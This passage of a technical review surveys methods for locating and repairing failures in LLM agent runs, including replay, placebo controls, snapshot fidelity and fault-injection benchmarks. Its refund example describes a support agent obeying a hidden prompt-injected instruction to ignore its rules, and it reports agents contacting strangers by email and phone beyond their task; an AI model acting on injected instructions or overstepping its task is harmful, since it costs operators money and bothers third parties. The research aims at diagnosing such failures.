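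| Replace an observation | The download returns 2024 figures | The data caused the failure, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing them |
| Edit the history | The request at step 1 includes a reminder to check the year | Missing or misleading information caused the failure |
| Swap the model | A stronger model takes over from step 5 | A better model could still have saved the run at that point |

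To force an action, somebody has to supply the right one. Swapping the model changes every later decision at once, so a single swap does not identify a step. A developer could repeat the swap from later and later points to find when it stops helping.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* lists four kinds of test that involve editing the history: repairing errors in it, attributing the same text to a different source, substituting neutral or idealised text of the same length, and inserting an error. In one experiment it cites, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Because the wording was identical, the apparent source must have made the difference.

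An edited history may no longer match the state of the world. If a developer rewrites step 2 of the ferry record to say that the web agent downloaded the 2024 file, but leaves the 2023 file on disk, the script will still return 11. The title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes this mismatch. Continuing the run after editing only the history measures only the effect of what the agents were told. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer must restart the run from before the mistake or correct both the files and the history.

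Researchers can also change the agent's environment and leave its instructions alone. In ChainSWE, another experiment cited in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to build on the code left by earlier fixes.

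### Estimating effects with Causal Agent Replay

Shah models a run as a chain of causes:

run = s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

Before step k, the agent has an input s(k), which contains its instructions, tool descriptions and the messages so far. The model draws an action a(k) at random, with probabilities that depend on this input, and the environment returns a result o(k). A function supplied by the user calculates the outcome y, a score from 0 to 1. Shah prefers that this function use a fixed rule, such as checking whether the agent issued a refund, because a judge's mistakes would add noise.

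The tool estimates the effect of redrawing step k from K continuations:

effect(k) = 1 − (share of the K continuations that fail)

The 1 stands for the original run, which failed. The tool reports confidence intervals for the share and the effect. It calculates the effect's interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the effect on random resamples of the results.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose that it would refuse 60% of the time if it made the decision again. The effects would then be as follows:

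| Redrawn step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% |
| Decide to refund | 60% |
| Call the refund tool | 0% |
| Write the confirmation | 0% |

The harmless lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, because resampling the lookup also resamples the decision. Shah's commitment rule picks the decision because it is the later of the two, and skips the tool call, which only carried the decision out. The rule does not explain why the agent decided to refund, but a developer could test whether the hidden instruction was the cause by deleting it and replaying from the decision.

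### Two errors that fail only together

The commitment rule names one step even when two share the blame, whereas Shapley values divide it. For Shah's artificial system, in which two steps must both go wrong and each does so 30% of the time when redrawn, the calculation starts with the chance of failure for each combination of steps that the tool keeps as they happened:

| Steps kept | Chance of failure |
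|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

A step adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 to the chance of failure if the tool fixes it first, and 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 if the tool fixes it second. The average is the step's share:

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the drop in the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09 when both steps are redrawn.

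The single-step effects do not add up in this way. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers the chance of failure to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects sum to 1.61 because both include the benefit of redrawing the second step.

Shah's program came close to the true shares and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. It also correctly identified the middle step as decisive in another artificial system, which had three steps. Shah tested the program on no other cases with a known answer, so its accuracy on real agent failures is unknown.

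The Shapley calculation in particular could go wrong on real runs, because it sometimes keeps a later action while redrawing an earlier one. In the ferry run, it might keep the coding agent's command to read the 2023 file after the web agent had fetched the 2024 file instead. The script would crash, and the crash would count as evidence about step 2. This cannot happen in an artificial system whose steps are independent.

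### Testing a hypothesis with DoVer

Causal Agent Replay can test every step without any theory of what went wrong, whereas *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a judge's guess. The paper applies this method mainly to Magentic-One, whose orchestrator makes a new plan when the old one is not working, so one log can contain several attempts at the task. A model splits the log into these attempts, names a suspect step in each and writes a correction. DoVer then loads the checkpoint for that step, inserts the correction and runs the system from there three times. It can change only the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to other agents.

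To get better guesses, the researchers first improved the judge's prompt. GPT-4o often named a step number higher than the number of steps in the log. Numbering the steps raised its step accuracy from 15% to 40% on the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When and from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One runs. Some of the low early scores for judges were therefore due to miscounting.

DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. Otherwise, a model checks whether the agents followed the correction. If they did so in at least two continuations, DoVer measures progress through up to five milestones from a human solution. A gain of more than 20% partly validates the hypothesis, and a smaller gain refutes it. All other cases are inconclusive.

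The published Who&When logs did not contain enough information to restart a run, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues reran the tasks with GPT-4o and collected new failures.

| Source of tasks | Attempts edited | Continuations that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
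| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In a different system, where agents solve maths problems in a group conversation, 49% of continuations succeeded. These are percentages of continuations, not tasks, and a task could have several edited attempts.

Where the correction enters the run seems to matter. The researchers also tried two methods that criticise a run only after it finishes. One rewrites the final answer, and the other adds the criticism as a message and gives the agents an extra round. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When.

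One refuted hypothesis, from a question about a Florida train, was the judge's claim that the web surfer had failed to find a data file. The web surfer had already opened that file. The correction was an instruction to open it, which the web surfer followed, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the correction was to jump to the foot of an article, but the web surfer had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive tasks. Newer agents might follow corrections more reliably than GPT-4o did, though they would still need the right tools.

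A refutation does not rule out the step, because a poor correction at the right step would also fail. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that an intervention can rescue a run without coming at the earliest cause of the failure. Telling the checking agent to compare the years would rescue the ferry run at step 5, although the wrong file arrived at step 2. The model that writes DoVer's corrections also sees the correct answer to the task, so some corrections may contain hints that a developer without the answer could not give.

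### Repairs as evidence

Bonagiri and colleagues designed CausalFlow for single agents. It tests every step except the last, rather than starting with a hypothesis. Among the replacements that make the run succeed, it keeps the one that changes the original text least.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43%. The rate was 52% for school arithmetic, 41% for short programming tasks, 22% for hard web questions and 45% for medical questions that required browsing. Because a model had assessed the outcomes of the web and medical tasks, the researchers checked 30 claimed repairs from each set. They could reach a verdict on 51 of the 60 repairs, and judged 45 to be genuine.

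CausalFlow also shows the correct answer to the model that proposes replacements, though it instructs the model not to use the answer directly. When the researchers withheld the answer, the share of proposals that worked fell by 21 percentage points on the hard web questions and by 6 points on the medical ones. The share rose by 6 points on the programming tasks, where tests can check a proposal.

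A high repair rate does not prove that a method has found the cause of a failure. On the programming tasks, a method called Self-Refine repaired 80% of failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate, without looking for a faulty step. It had the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer. CausalFlow made smaller edits, but a single step in these runs produces all the code, so replacing that step is close to solving the task again.

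*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to revise the attribution. A model names a suspect step and writes a repair for that diagnosis, and the method replays the run with the repair in place. If the repaired run succeeds, the model compares the two runs before giving its final attribution. On four benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model. Its gains were largest on runs with structured tool calls, and it can also work without the correct answer to the task.

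The repair is a message inserted into the recorded conversation. Any extra message might prompt an agent to think again, so Lin and colleagues also tested placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step. These controls support the method's logic, but according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the controls ran at a temperature of 0.2 and the actual repairs at 0, so the two groups differed in more than the message.

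### Causal discovery without intervention

A method can use the language of causes and interventions without changing anything in a run. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, infer causes from existing logs. They draw a graph showing which agents used which other agents' output, then reverse its arrows. They identify the agent at fault using Shapley values and a simulation of each agent performing normally.

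To find the decisive step, the method describes each step by its technical difficulty, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its content. It uses statistical tests to find dependencies between these features and an algorithm to determine the direction of each dependency. It then ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. The method simulates an ideal version of each candidate step but does not execute that version.

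Its step accuracy was 36.2% on the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When and 18.2% on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for the best GPT-4o procedure. But the researchers used 80% of the benchmark for training and 10% for validation. If the scores come from the remaining 10%, they are based on about 13 CaptainAgent runs and 6 Magentic-One runs.

The reasoning behind the reversed arrows is also hard to follow. In the researchers' example, one agent collects bad data, which causes a second agent's analysis to fail. Both the data and the causation run from the first agent to the second, so an arrow from the second to the first reverses cause and effect. The reversed graph might still help a search that starts from the symptom. Removing the reversal lowered step accuracy by 8 points, but that is about one run in a test set of 13.

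The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the recorded context includes everything that influences more than one step. If a slow website affects two agents and the log does not record the delay, the algorithm may wrongly identify one agent's behavior as the cause of the other's.

In a separate test, Ma, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o revise the step their method had identified in each of 50 failed runs, then ran the tasks again from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% for a random repair and 15.4% with no repair. This is better evidence than the simulated interventions because the tasks were actually rerun. It supports using the diagnoses to guide repairs, though the targeted rewrites may also have been better written than the random ones.

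### What replay costs

A judge can read a log in one model call, but replay can take thousands. If a run has n steps with one model call each, and the continuations are as long as the original, testing every step K times takes this many calls:

K × n(n + 1) / 2

With K = 20, that is 420 calls for the six-step ferry run and 25,500 for a 50-step run. Testing only three suspect steps in the longer run would take at most 3,000 calls. DoVer, which tests only the steps a judge suspects, needs about 4 to 12 continuations per failed task, plus calls to split the log, write the corrections and assess the results.

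Shapley values take more computation. The number of combinations doubles with each added step, from 64 for six steps to about a quadrillion for 50, so Shah samples random orders and sets a budget. Ten orders of the six ferry steps, with 20 continuations per combination, would still require 1,200 continuations.

CausalFlow's experiments were cheap because they used inexpensive models and had a model predict most outcomes. Bonagiri and colleagues spent about $85 on the main experiments. That comes to 5 cents per repair on the programming tasks and 51 cents on the hard web questions, including the cost of the original runs. Replaying complex systems can be much more expensive. *MASIF* (2026) replayed runs with and without a local correction in seven configurations, sampling 50 successful and 50 failed runs from each because replaying them all would have cost too much.

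The system also has to support restarts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues needed about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time to add checkpoints to the maths system. That system has no lasting environment beyond the conversation and its settings. A system that edits databases or controls a browser would take more work.

### Tools with real effects

Replaying a step can repeat its effects on the world. If the support agent's refund tool is connected to a real payment system, 20 continuations could issue 20 refunds. Research tasks carry the same risk. In one Who&When run, the agents could not find a figure online and tried to get it by email, live chat and telephone. In another, they tried to post a request for help on a website. A developer who replayed such runs against the live internet might contact strangers repeatedly.

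Shah avoids the problem by using simulated tools and does not cover tools with real side effects. CausalFlow runs its generated programs in isolated containers. Neither approach transfers easily to a system that depends on other companies' services. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay above other evidence of what a step contributed, but note that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services make it less precise.

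Playing back recorded tool results is safe, but it works only while the agents make the same requests as before. The ferry recording contains the 2023 file but not the 2024 one. If the replayed web agent asks for the 2024 file, the developer must either contact the real site or invent a reply. Contacting the site is harmless when the tool only downloads a public file. For a payment or an email, the developer needs a simulated service, and the result of the replay then depends on how closely the simulation matches the real service.

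## Whether a replay is faithful and a repair more than chance

When a replay with one changed step succeeds, the change may not be the reason. The restored state may differ from the original, or the agents might have succeeded on a second try even without the change. Suppose a developer replays the ferry run with the 2024 file and gets the right answer. A tool that failed in the original run may have worked this time, or the checking agent may catch a wrong year in half of all runs anyway.

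### Copies that match one another but not the original

One way to check a snapshot is to restore it several times and see whether the copies behave alike. Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp showed in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) that a faulty snapshot can pass this check. In their test environment, tool calls failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the language model with a fixed program that retried each failed call, so the model added no randomness. They took snapshots in 24 states, restored each one five times, and compared the copies with the live run, which had continued without being restored.

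The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one, even though the snapshots were byte-for-byte identical.

The restored copies differed from the live run because the snapshot did not record how far the run had got through its sequence of random numbers. A starting value, the seed, determines this sequence. If the live run had used 12 numbers before the snapshot, it went on to the thirteenth, while every restored copy started again at the first. The copies therefore all had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the live run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning also worked, because this used up the same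 numbers.

The final grade was the same in every case because the program retried its calls until they succeeded. The experiment therefore found no effect on any result, and checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. A language model might abandon a tool after one failed call, and then the position in the sequence could decide the outcome, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

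They found another silent error in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps that agents operate by writing code. Copying the saved database files back had no effect and raised no error, because the program kept using the databases it held in memory. Checking the screen is also unreliable, because a hidden configuration file can change while the screenshot stays the same, as Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery*, a study of agents that operate computers.

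### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that replay-based studies report a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unmodified reference run. The reference has to come from a separate execution, either the live run or a state rebuilt from the recorded actions, and the researchers set the required rate in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement in the replay methods they examined, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay.

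The kind of agreement a replay needs depends on the claim it supports. Exact agreement means that two continuations with the same random numbers are identical step by step. A developer needs this to say what would have happened in a particular run if a single step had been different. Distributional agreement means that restored and uninterrupted runs have the same chance of each outcome, even if no two runs are alike. This is enough to estimate how much a correction raises the success rate, but it takes many runs to establish. If about half of the runs succeed, a developer needs roughly 770 restored runs and as many uninterrupted ones to estimate the difference in their success rates to within 5 percentage points.

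Even if a snapshot is unfaithful, comparing corrected and uncorrected continuations from the same restored state still gives a fair estimate of what the correction does in that state. The certificate supports the further claim that the correction would have had the same effect in the original run.

### How much has to match

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how much the verdict on a replay depends on what one compares. Liu and Lu took all 71 failures from an archive of AppWorld runs and reran the recorded code without querying the model again. They set the random seed once at the start in one condition, and also reset it before every interaction with the apps in the other. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the archive.

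| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed also reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from differences in harmless-looking text. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was a different expiry time on a login token, the code an app issues to a user who has logged in. When Liu and Lu ignored the text and let the code keep running, 24 of the 25 runs ended with the right database changes and test results, and the other did not finish in time. However, a live agent would have seen the text and could have reacted to it.

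Looser checks accept more runs but can miss differences that matter later. One archived run included 20 logins, and both of its reconstructions, one with the seed set once and the other with it reset repeatedly, passed every check. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use an early login token. With the seed set once, the token still worked and the program could change the user's playlists. With repeated resets, all 20 logins had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it and the app rejected it. Liu and Lu did not measure whether such differences change the result of any repair.

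### Hosted models

Exact agreement is hard to get when a company other than the developer hosts the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers process requests in batches, so other customers' requests can affect the calculation. Setting a seed may not help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. All 34 calls matched on a server they controlled.

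Providers can also ignore a setting without reporting an error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose documentation says the temperature setting has no effect. Two identical requests at temperature zero differed by about 13% in the amount of reasoning they produced. For models like these, a developer can aim only for distributional agreement and has to measure how often an unchanged run succeeds.

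### Runs that recover unaided

Agents can often recover from a failure without help. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a coding agent failed 181 attempts to fix real bugs in Python programs, and a plain second attempt succeeded in 29.8% of those cases. Chance can also make a successful run fail when it is repeated. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

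The point where a run restarts also affects its chance of success, even without any correction. Bang and colleagues took tasks that a computer-using agent had failed and let the same agent try again from the beginning, from just before the suspected error, or from a random earlier step. With the same number of retries, the agent solved more tasks from either mid-run point than from the beginning, and the advantage was largest when retries were few. So if a mid-run correction beats a complete rerun, the gain may come from the restart point rather than the correction. Comparing the correction with a placebo replay, which starts from the same point but repeats the original action, controls for this.

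A fair comparison can shrink the apparent benefit of a repair. In *REPOT*, Mazaheri (2026) tested a method that keeps the valid part of a failed plan and asks the model to rewrite the rest. The method solved 3 to 11 percentage points more puzzles than a single attempt, depending on the model. Compared with asking for a whole new plan at the same cost, it was 3.8 points better with a Gemini model, about equal with two other models, and worse with a small GPT model.

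### What SymTrace repaired

Luan and colleagues tried to distinguish real repairs from chance successes on a larger scale. They ran 200 web tasks on three agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and collected the 536 failures in a dataset called SymFail. Four annotators marked the earliest step in each failure at which someone could have acted on the error.

The replay tool SymTrace restarts the system and intercepts its calls to models and tools. As long as each request matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded reply. At the chosen step, it stops returning recorded replies and the system continues live. If a request does not match, the replay ends instead of continuing with the wrong history.

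The original failure recurred in 68% of attempts when Luan and colleagues reran the tasks, and in 81% when they used SymTrace. With SymTrace, the earlier part of the run matched the record every time, so the remaining variation came from steps the system generated afresh, outside services, and mistakes by the model that judged whether two failures were the same. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a type of request it had answered in the original run. SymTrace's advantage over rerunning was 10 percentage points when it held only two or three recorded events fixed, as it did for 71% of the failures, and 26 points when it held at least nine.

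Luan and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the failures. Their own method, SymTrace, checks each step for four symptoms: breaking a constraint in the task, repeating an action without progress, continuing despite an unresolved error, and acting against a stated plan. When a step looks suspicious enough, SymTrace returns to it and adds a message that lists the symptoms and the evidence.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
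|---|---|---|
| Message about the symptoms at the suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |
| Complete rerun | 3 | 6.9% |
| Complete rerun, told to reflect on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Complete rerun, with a critic's advice on the failed answer | 3 | 3.7% |
| General message at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| General message at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |

Some reruns count as repairs although they fixed nothing. One question asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because it could not get the weather records from the web pages it read. A rerun had no records either. It answered 30% based on general weather patterns, said so, and passed because 30% was correct.

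The targeted method's lead is large and appears in all three frameworks, but the comparison lacks several controls. Nobody replayed the suspicious step without a message, so we don't know how often agents would have recovered unaided. The random-step condition comes closest, and its 3.7% recovery rate suggests that restarting mid-run achieves little by itself. But the targeted method tends to pick early steps, which leave an agent more chances to recover, so the random steps may have been harder to recover from. The random condition also used a vaguer message. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from the advice.

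The reruns may also have been a weak baseline. Their prompt asked only for a final answer and a short note about what evidence would be needed, which could discourage an agent from searching. The "critic" was the same paragraph of advice for every failure. Across the 536 failures, the plain reruns made 1,021 recorded API calls, while the targeted interventions made 1,328 despite having one attempt instead of three. If every unrepaired failure received all three reruns, the plain reruns averaged less than one recorded call per attempt, so either many of them did almost nothing or the log missed some of their calls.

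A replay can also be unfaithful because SymTrace can return the recorded reply to an earlier action without repeating the action. Of the 200 tasks, 70 involved changing something on a website. If an agent had saved a form before the suspicious step, the replayed agent would see a message that the form was saved, but the saved form might no longer be on the website. Luan and colleagues kept such cases in the results.

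### Scoring a diagnosis against a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (October 2026), by Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis, makes the placebo part of the score. It is a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The model reads the whole record of a failed run, names one step t and proposes one replacement action a′. The benchmark restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's own action at that step, and subtracts:

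repair(t, a′) = success rate with a′ at step t − success rate with the original action at step t

The second term, the placebo, estimates the same quantity as Shen and colleagues' prefix value V(t), which is the chance of success if the system keeps the first t steps unchanged. Bonagiri and colleagues did not subtract a comparable term from CausalFlow's 43% repair rate, so an unknown share of those repairs may have been due to chance.

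The runs take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, and before every intervention the program checks that each earlier result reappears exactly. Fixed rules grade the final state, down to the cent for refunds. The diagnosing model cannot pass advice to the agent, because the benchmark deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement action. This rules out the possibility that the agent reconsidered because of an extra message rather than the corrected step.

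To exclude failures that were just bad luck, Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and recovered at most once in five tries when restarted at its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. This left 62 failures, all by small models, with a median of 59 steps.

Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models Canale and Soulis tested, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32 points, but gained 47 when it could reason for longer. The other Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. They estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 84 failures.

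When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action as a placebo, 28% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had chosen these failures for their persistence. Many random steps probably came early enough for the agent to reconsider. Without the placebo, these successes would look like successful repairs. Subtracting the placebo success rate also reversed the ranking of two models. Runs succeeded slightly more often after Claude Fable 5.1's corrections than after Claude Opus 5.5's (48% against 46%), but Claude Fable 5.1 chose steps from which the agents recovered more often unaided. After the subtraction, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36 points and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.

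Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by agreement with a label, which for each failure was the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement, at 87% of failures, but ranked eighth at repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. They conclude that agreeing on where a run went wrong and being able to repair it are different abilities.

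That conclusion may be right, but the correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence for it because the repair ranking is so noisy. When Canale and Soulis split the failures into random halves and ranked the models by repair on each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average. Agreement with the consensus therefore predicted repair about as well as repair on one half of the failures predicted repair on the other. Intervening at the consensus step also produced an average gain of 48 points, against 31 at other steps. A consensus of models may differ from the expert labels that other benchmarks use.

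In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45 points when diagnosing failures afterwards but only 31 when stepping in during the same runs. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

### One failure, three chosen steps

The 13 models disagreed most about the agent's failure on a request for late-delivery compensation. The agent issued its last four refunds at steps 39 to 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The grading program found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email.

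| Diagnosing models | Step | Replacement action | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
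| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The original refund at step 42 was evidently correct, and replacing it made every continuation fail. When the agent kept that refund and wrote its email again, it got the email right in three of five tries, so the bad email in the recorded run was partly due to chance. A score that gives credit for nearby steps would count blaming step 42 as almost right.

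Step 34 and step 43 are both defensible choices. Looking up the right order at step 34 may have given the agent information it later needed for the email, while writing a new email at step 43 fixed the visible mistake directly. The choice of order mattered as much as the choice of step. However, each action had five continuations, so a gap of 20 points is a difference of one run.

### Whether the best repair point is the cause

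Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the best place to repair a run need not be where the failure began. Their example is an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Under their score, a repair at either step counts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' definition for Who&When would select step 5. A successful repair, measured against a placebo, shows only that this action could still have saved the run at that step.

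Scoring by repair can favour a late step over the origin of the failure. After an early correction, the agent still has to do the rest of the task, and it may make another mistake. If it does so in a third of continuations, correcting the origin succeeds 67% of the time, while correcting the last wrong action might succeed every time. In the *ReplayRCA* results, replacements at the final step succeeded 90% of the time when models chose that step freely, compared with 29% for steps in the third quarter of a run. Part of this difference comes from the type of failure, since the models mostly chose the final step when a single action was missing at the end. The final step is not the best choice for every run. When GPT-6.1 Sol was forced to act there in every run, its gain fell from 45 points to 28.

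A repair can also fail when the diagnosis is right. As with DoVer, the correction may be poor, or the run may contain several independent mistakes that one action cannot fix. Failures with three or more kinds of error in the final state gained 13 points on average, compared with 74 for those with just a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. *BenchTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from reflecting on their failures, found that naming the right step did not help an agent avoid the failure unless the agent also understood what had gone wrong there. A repair score therefore measures both the choice of step and the quality of the correction.

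Placebo replays can help locate where a failure began. Repeating them at every step would trace V(t) along the run and show where the chance of success dropped, even if the easiest repair came much later. *ReplayRCA* has placebo results for only a few steps of each run, which is too few to trace the whole curve.

Such methods need failures that persist when the run restarts, and these may become rarer as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect a new set of these failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent that completed 92% of its compensation tasks at the first attempt. Of 210 first attempts, only three led to failures that recurred often enough to pass the first filter. When restarted with the original action, those three runs succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

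## Making labelled failures by injecting faults

Replay studies usually start from failures that agents produced on their own, so researchers have to wait for a suitable failure and then work out where the run went wrong. They can avoid both problems by inserting a known error into a successful run.

The work on Who&When showed that human labels are slow to produce, and they are also open to dispute. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success around ten steps that a human annotator had marked as mistakes, and found no drop at five of them. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who&When Pro* that Who&When is small and limited to text because good human labels are hard to get.

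### How the pipeline works

Applied to the ferry task, an injection pipeline would have five stages:

1. The system answers correctly, with 14 days, and the researchers save the run.
2. They choose a step and corrupt it. At step 2, for example, the web agent now downloads the 2023 file.
3. The other agents continue from there.
4. A program checks the final answer. If it is 11, the researchers keep the run. If the checking agent notices the wrong year and the team still answers 14, they discard it.
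5. The researchers record step 2 and the web agent as the label.

Nobody has to read the trace to label an injected fault, and one successful run can yield many failures. But failures made from the same run are not independent evidence. Zhao and colleagues left Who&When Pro out of *CatchBench* partly because its released data do not show which failures share a source.

### AgenTracer

*AgenTracer* combines fault injection with counterfactual replay, using runs from six agent systems on coding, maths and general assistant tasks. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution and proposed corrections one step at a time, starting from the first step. The first step whose correction made the run succeed became the label. For each successful run, *AgenTracer* picked several steps at random and corrupted them one at a time, stopping as soon as one made the run fail. This produced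 more than 2,000 labelled failures.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. It received half of its reward for naming the right agent and half for naming a step at or near the label:

step reward = exp(−(guess − label)² / 2)

A guess one step away from the label gets 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away gets 14%. The table shows step accuracy for models that did not see the correct answer to the task. The first three columns cover *AgenTracer*'s held-out data, and the last two cover the natural failures in Who&When.

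| Model | Coding | Maths | General tasks | CaptainAgent | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 13% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11% | 27% | 26% | 22% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 19% | 22% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 46% | 30% | 39% | 19% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 19% | 58% | 36% | 37% | 21% |

The trained model beat much larger ones on the held-out data, but on Who&When it was about level with Claude Sonnet 4. Its lead on the Magentic-One runs is one run out of 58. Newer judges now score higher than it does on the CaptainAgent runs.

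Its diagnoses also improved the performance of three agent systems by between 4.8% and 14.2% when given to them as feedback over several rounds of attempts. A general self-criticism method using GPT-4.1 made one of the systems worse.

### Aegis

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produced 9,533 failures from six agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. (An unrelated 2025 paper, also called *Aegis*, deals with failures between agents and their environments.) A separate model writes each error to fit the task and one of the 14 failure modes in MAST. The error might be an infinite loop in a coding task or a plausible but wrong calculation in a maths task. The model either changes the text an agent receives or replaces the agent's output, and it can corrupt several agents in one run.

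The labels name the faulty agents and their types of error, but not the steps. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave 600 of these conversations to GPT-4.1, which named exactly the labelled set of agents in 21% of them. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50%, but blaming every agent scored 49%. In 417 places, the labels also give a name that matches no agent in the conversation, though 275 of these names differ from an agent's name only in capital letters or spacing.

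### Who&When Pro

Who&When Pro, released in July 2026, is the largest of these collections, with 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks covering text, images and video. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step. According to Xu and Gao, it then causes an error at that step by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the run continues from there.

*ReCast* reports step accuracy on 1,251 of the text failures, and on Who&When for comparison:

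| Method | Who&When Pro | Who&When, CaptainAgent | Who&When, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26% | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 64% | 32% | 19% |
| ReCast | 91% | 45% | 33% |

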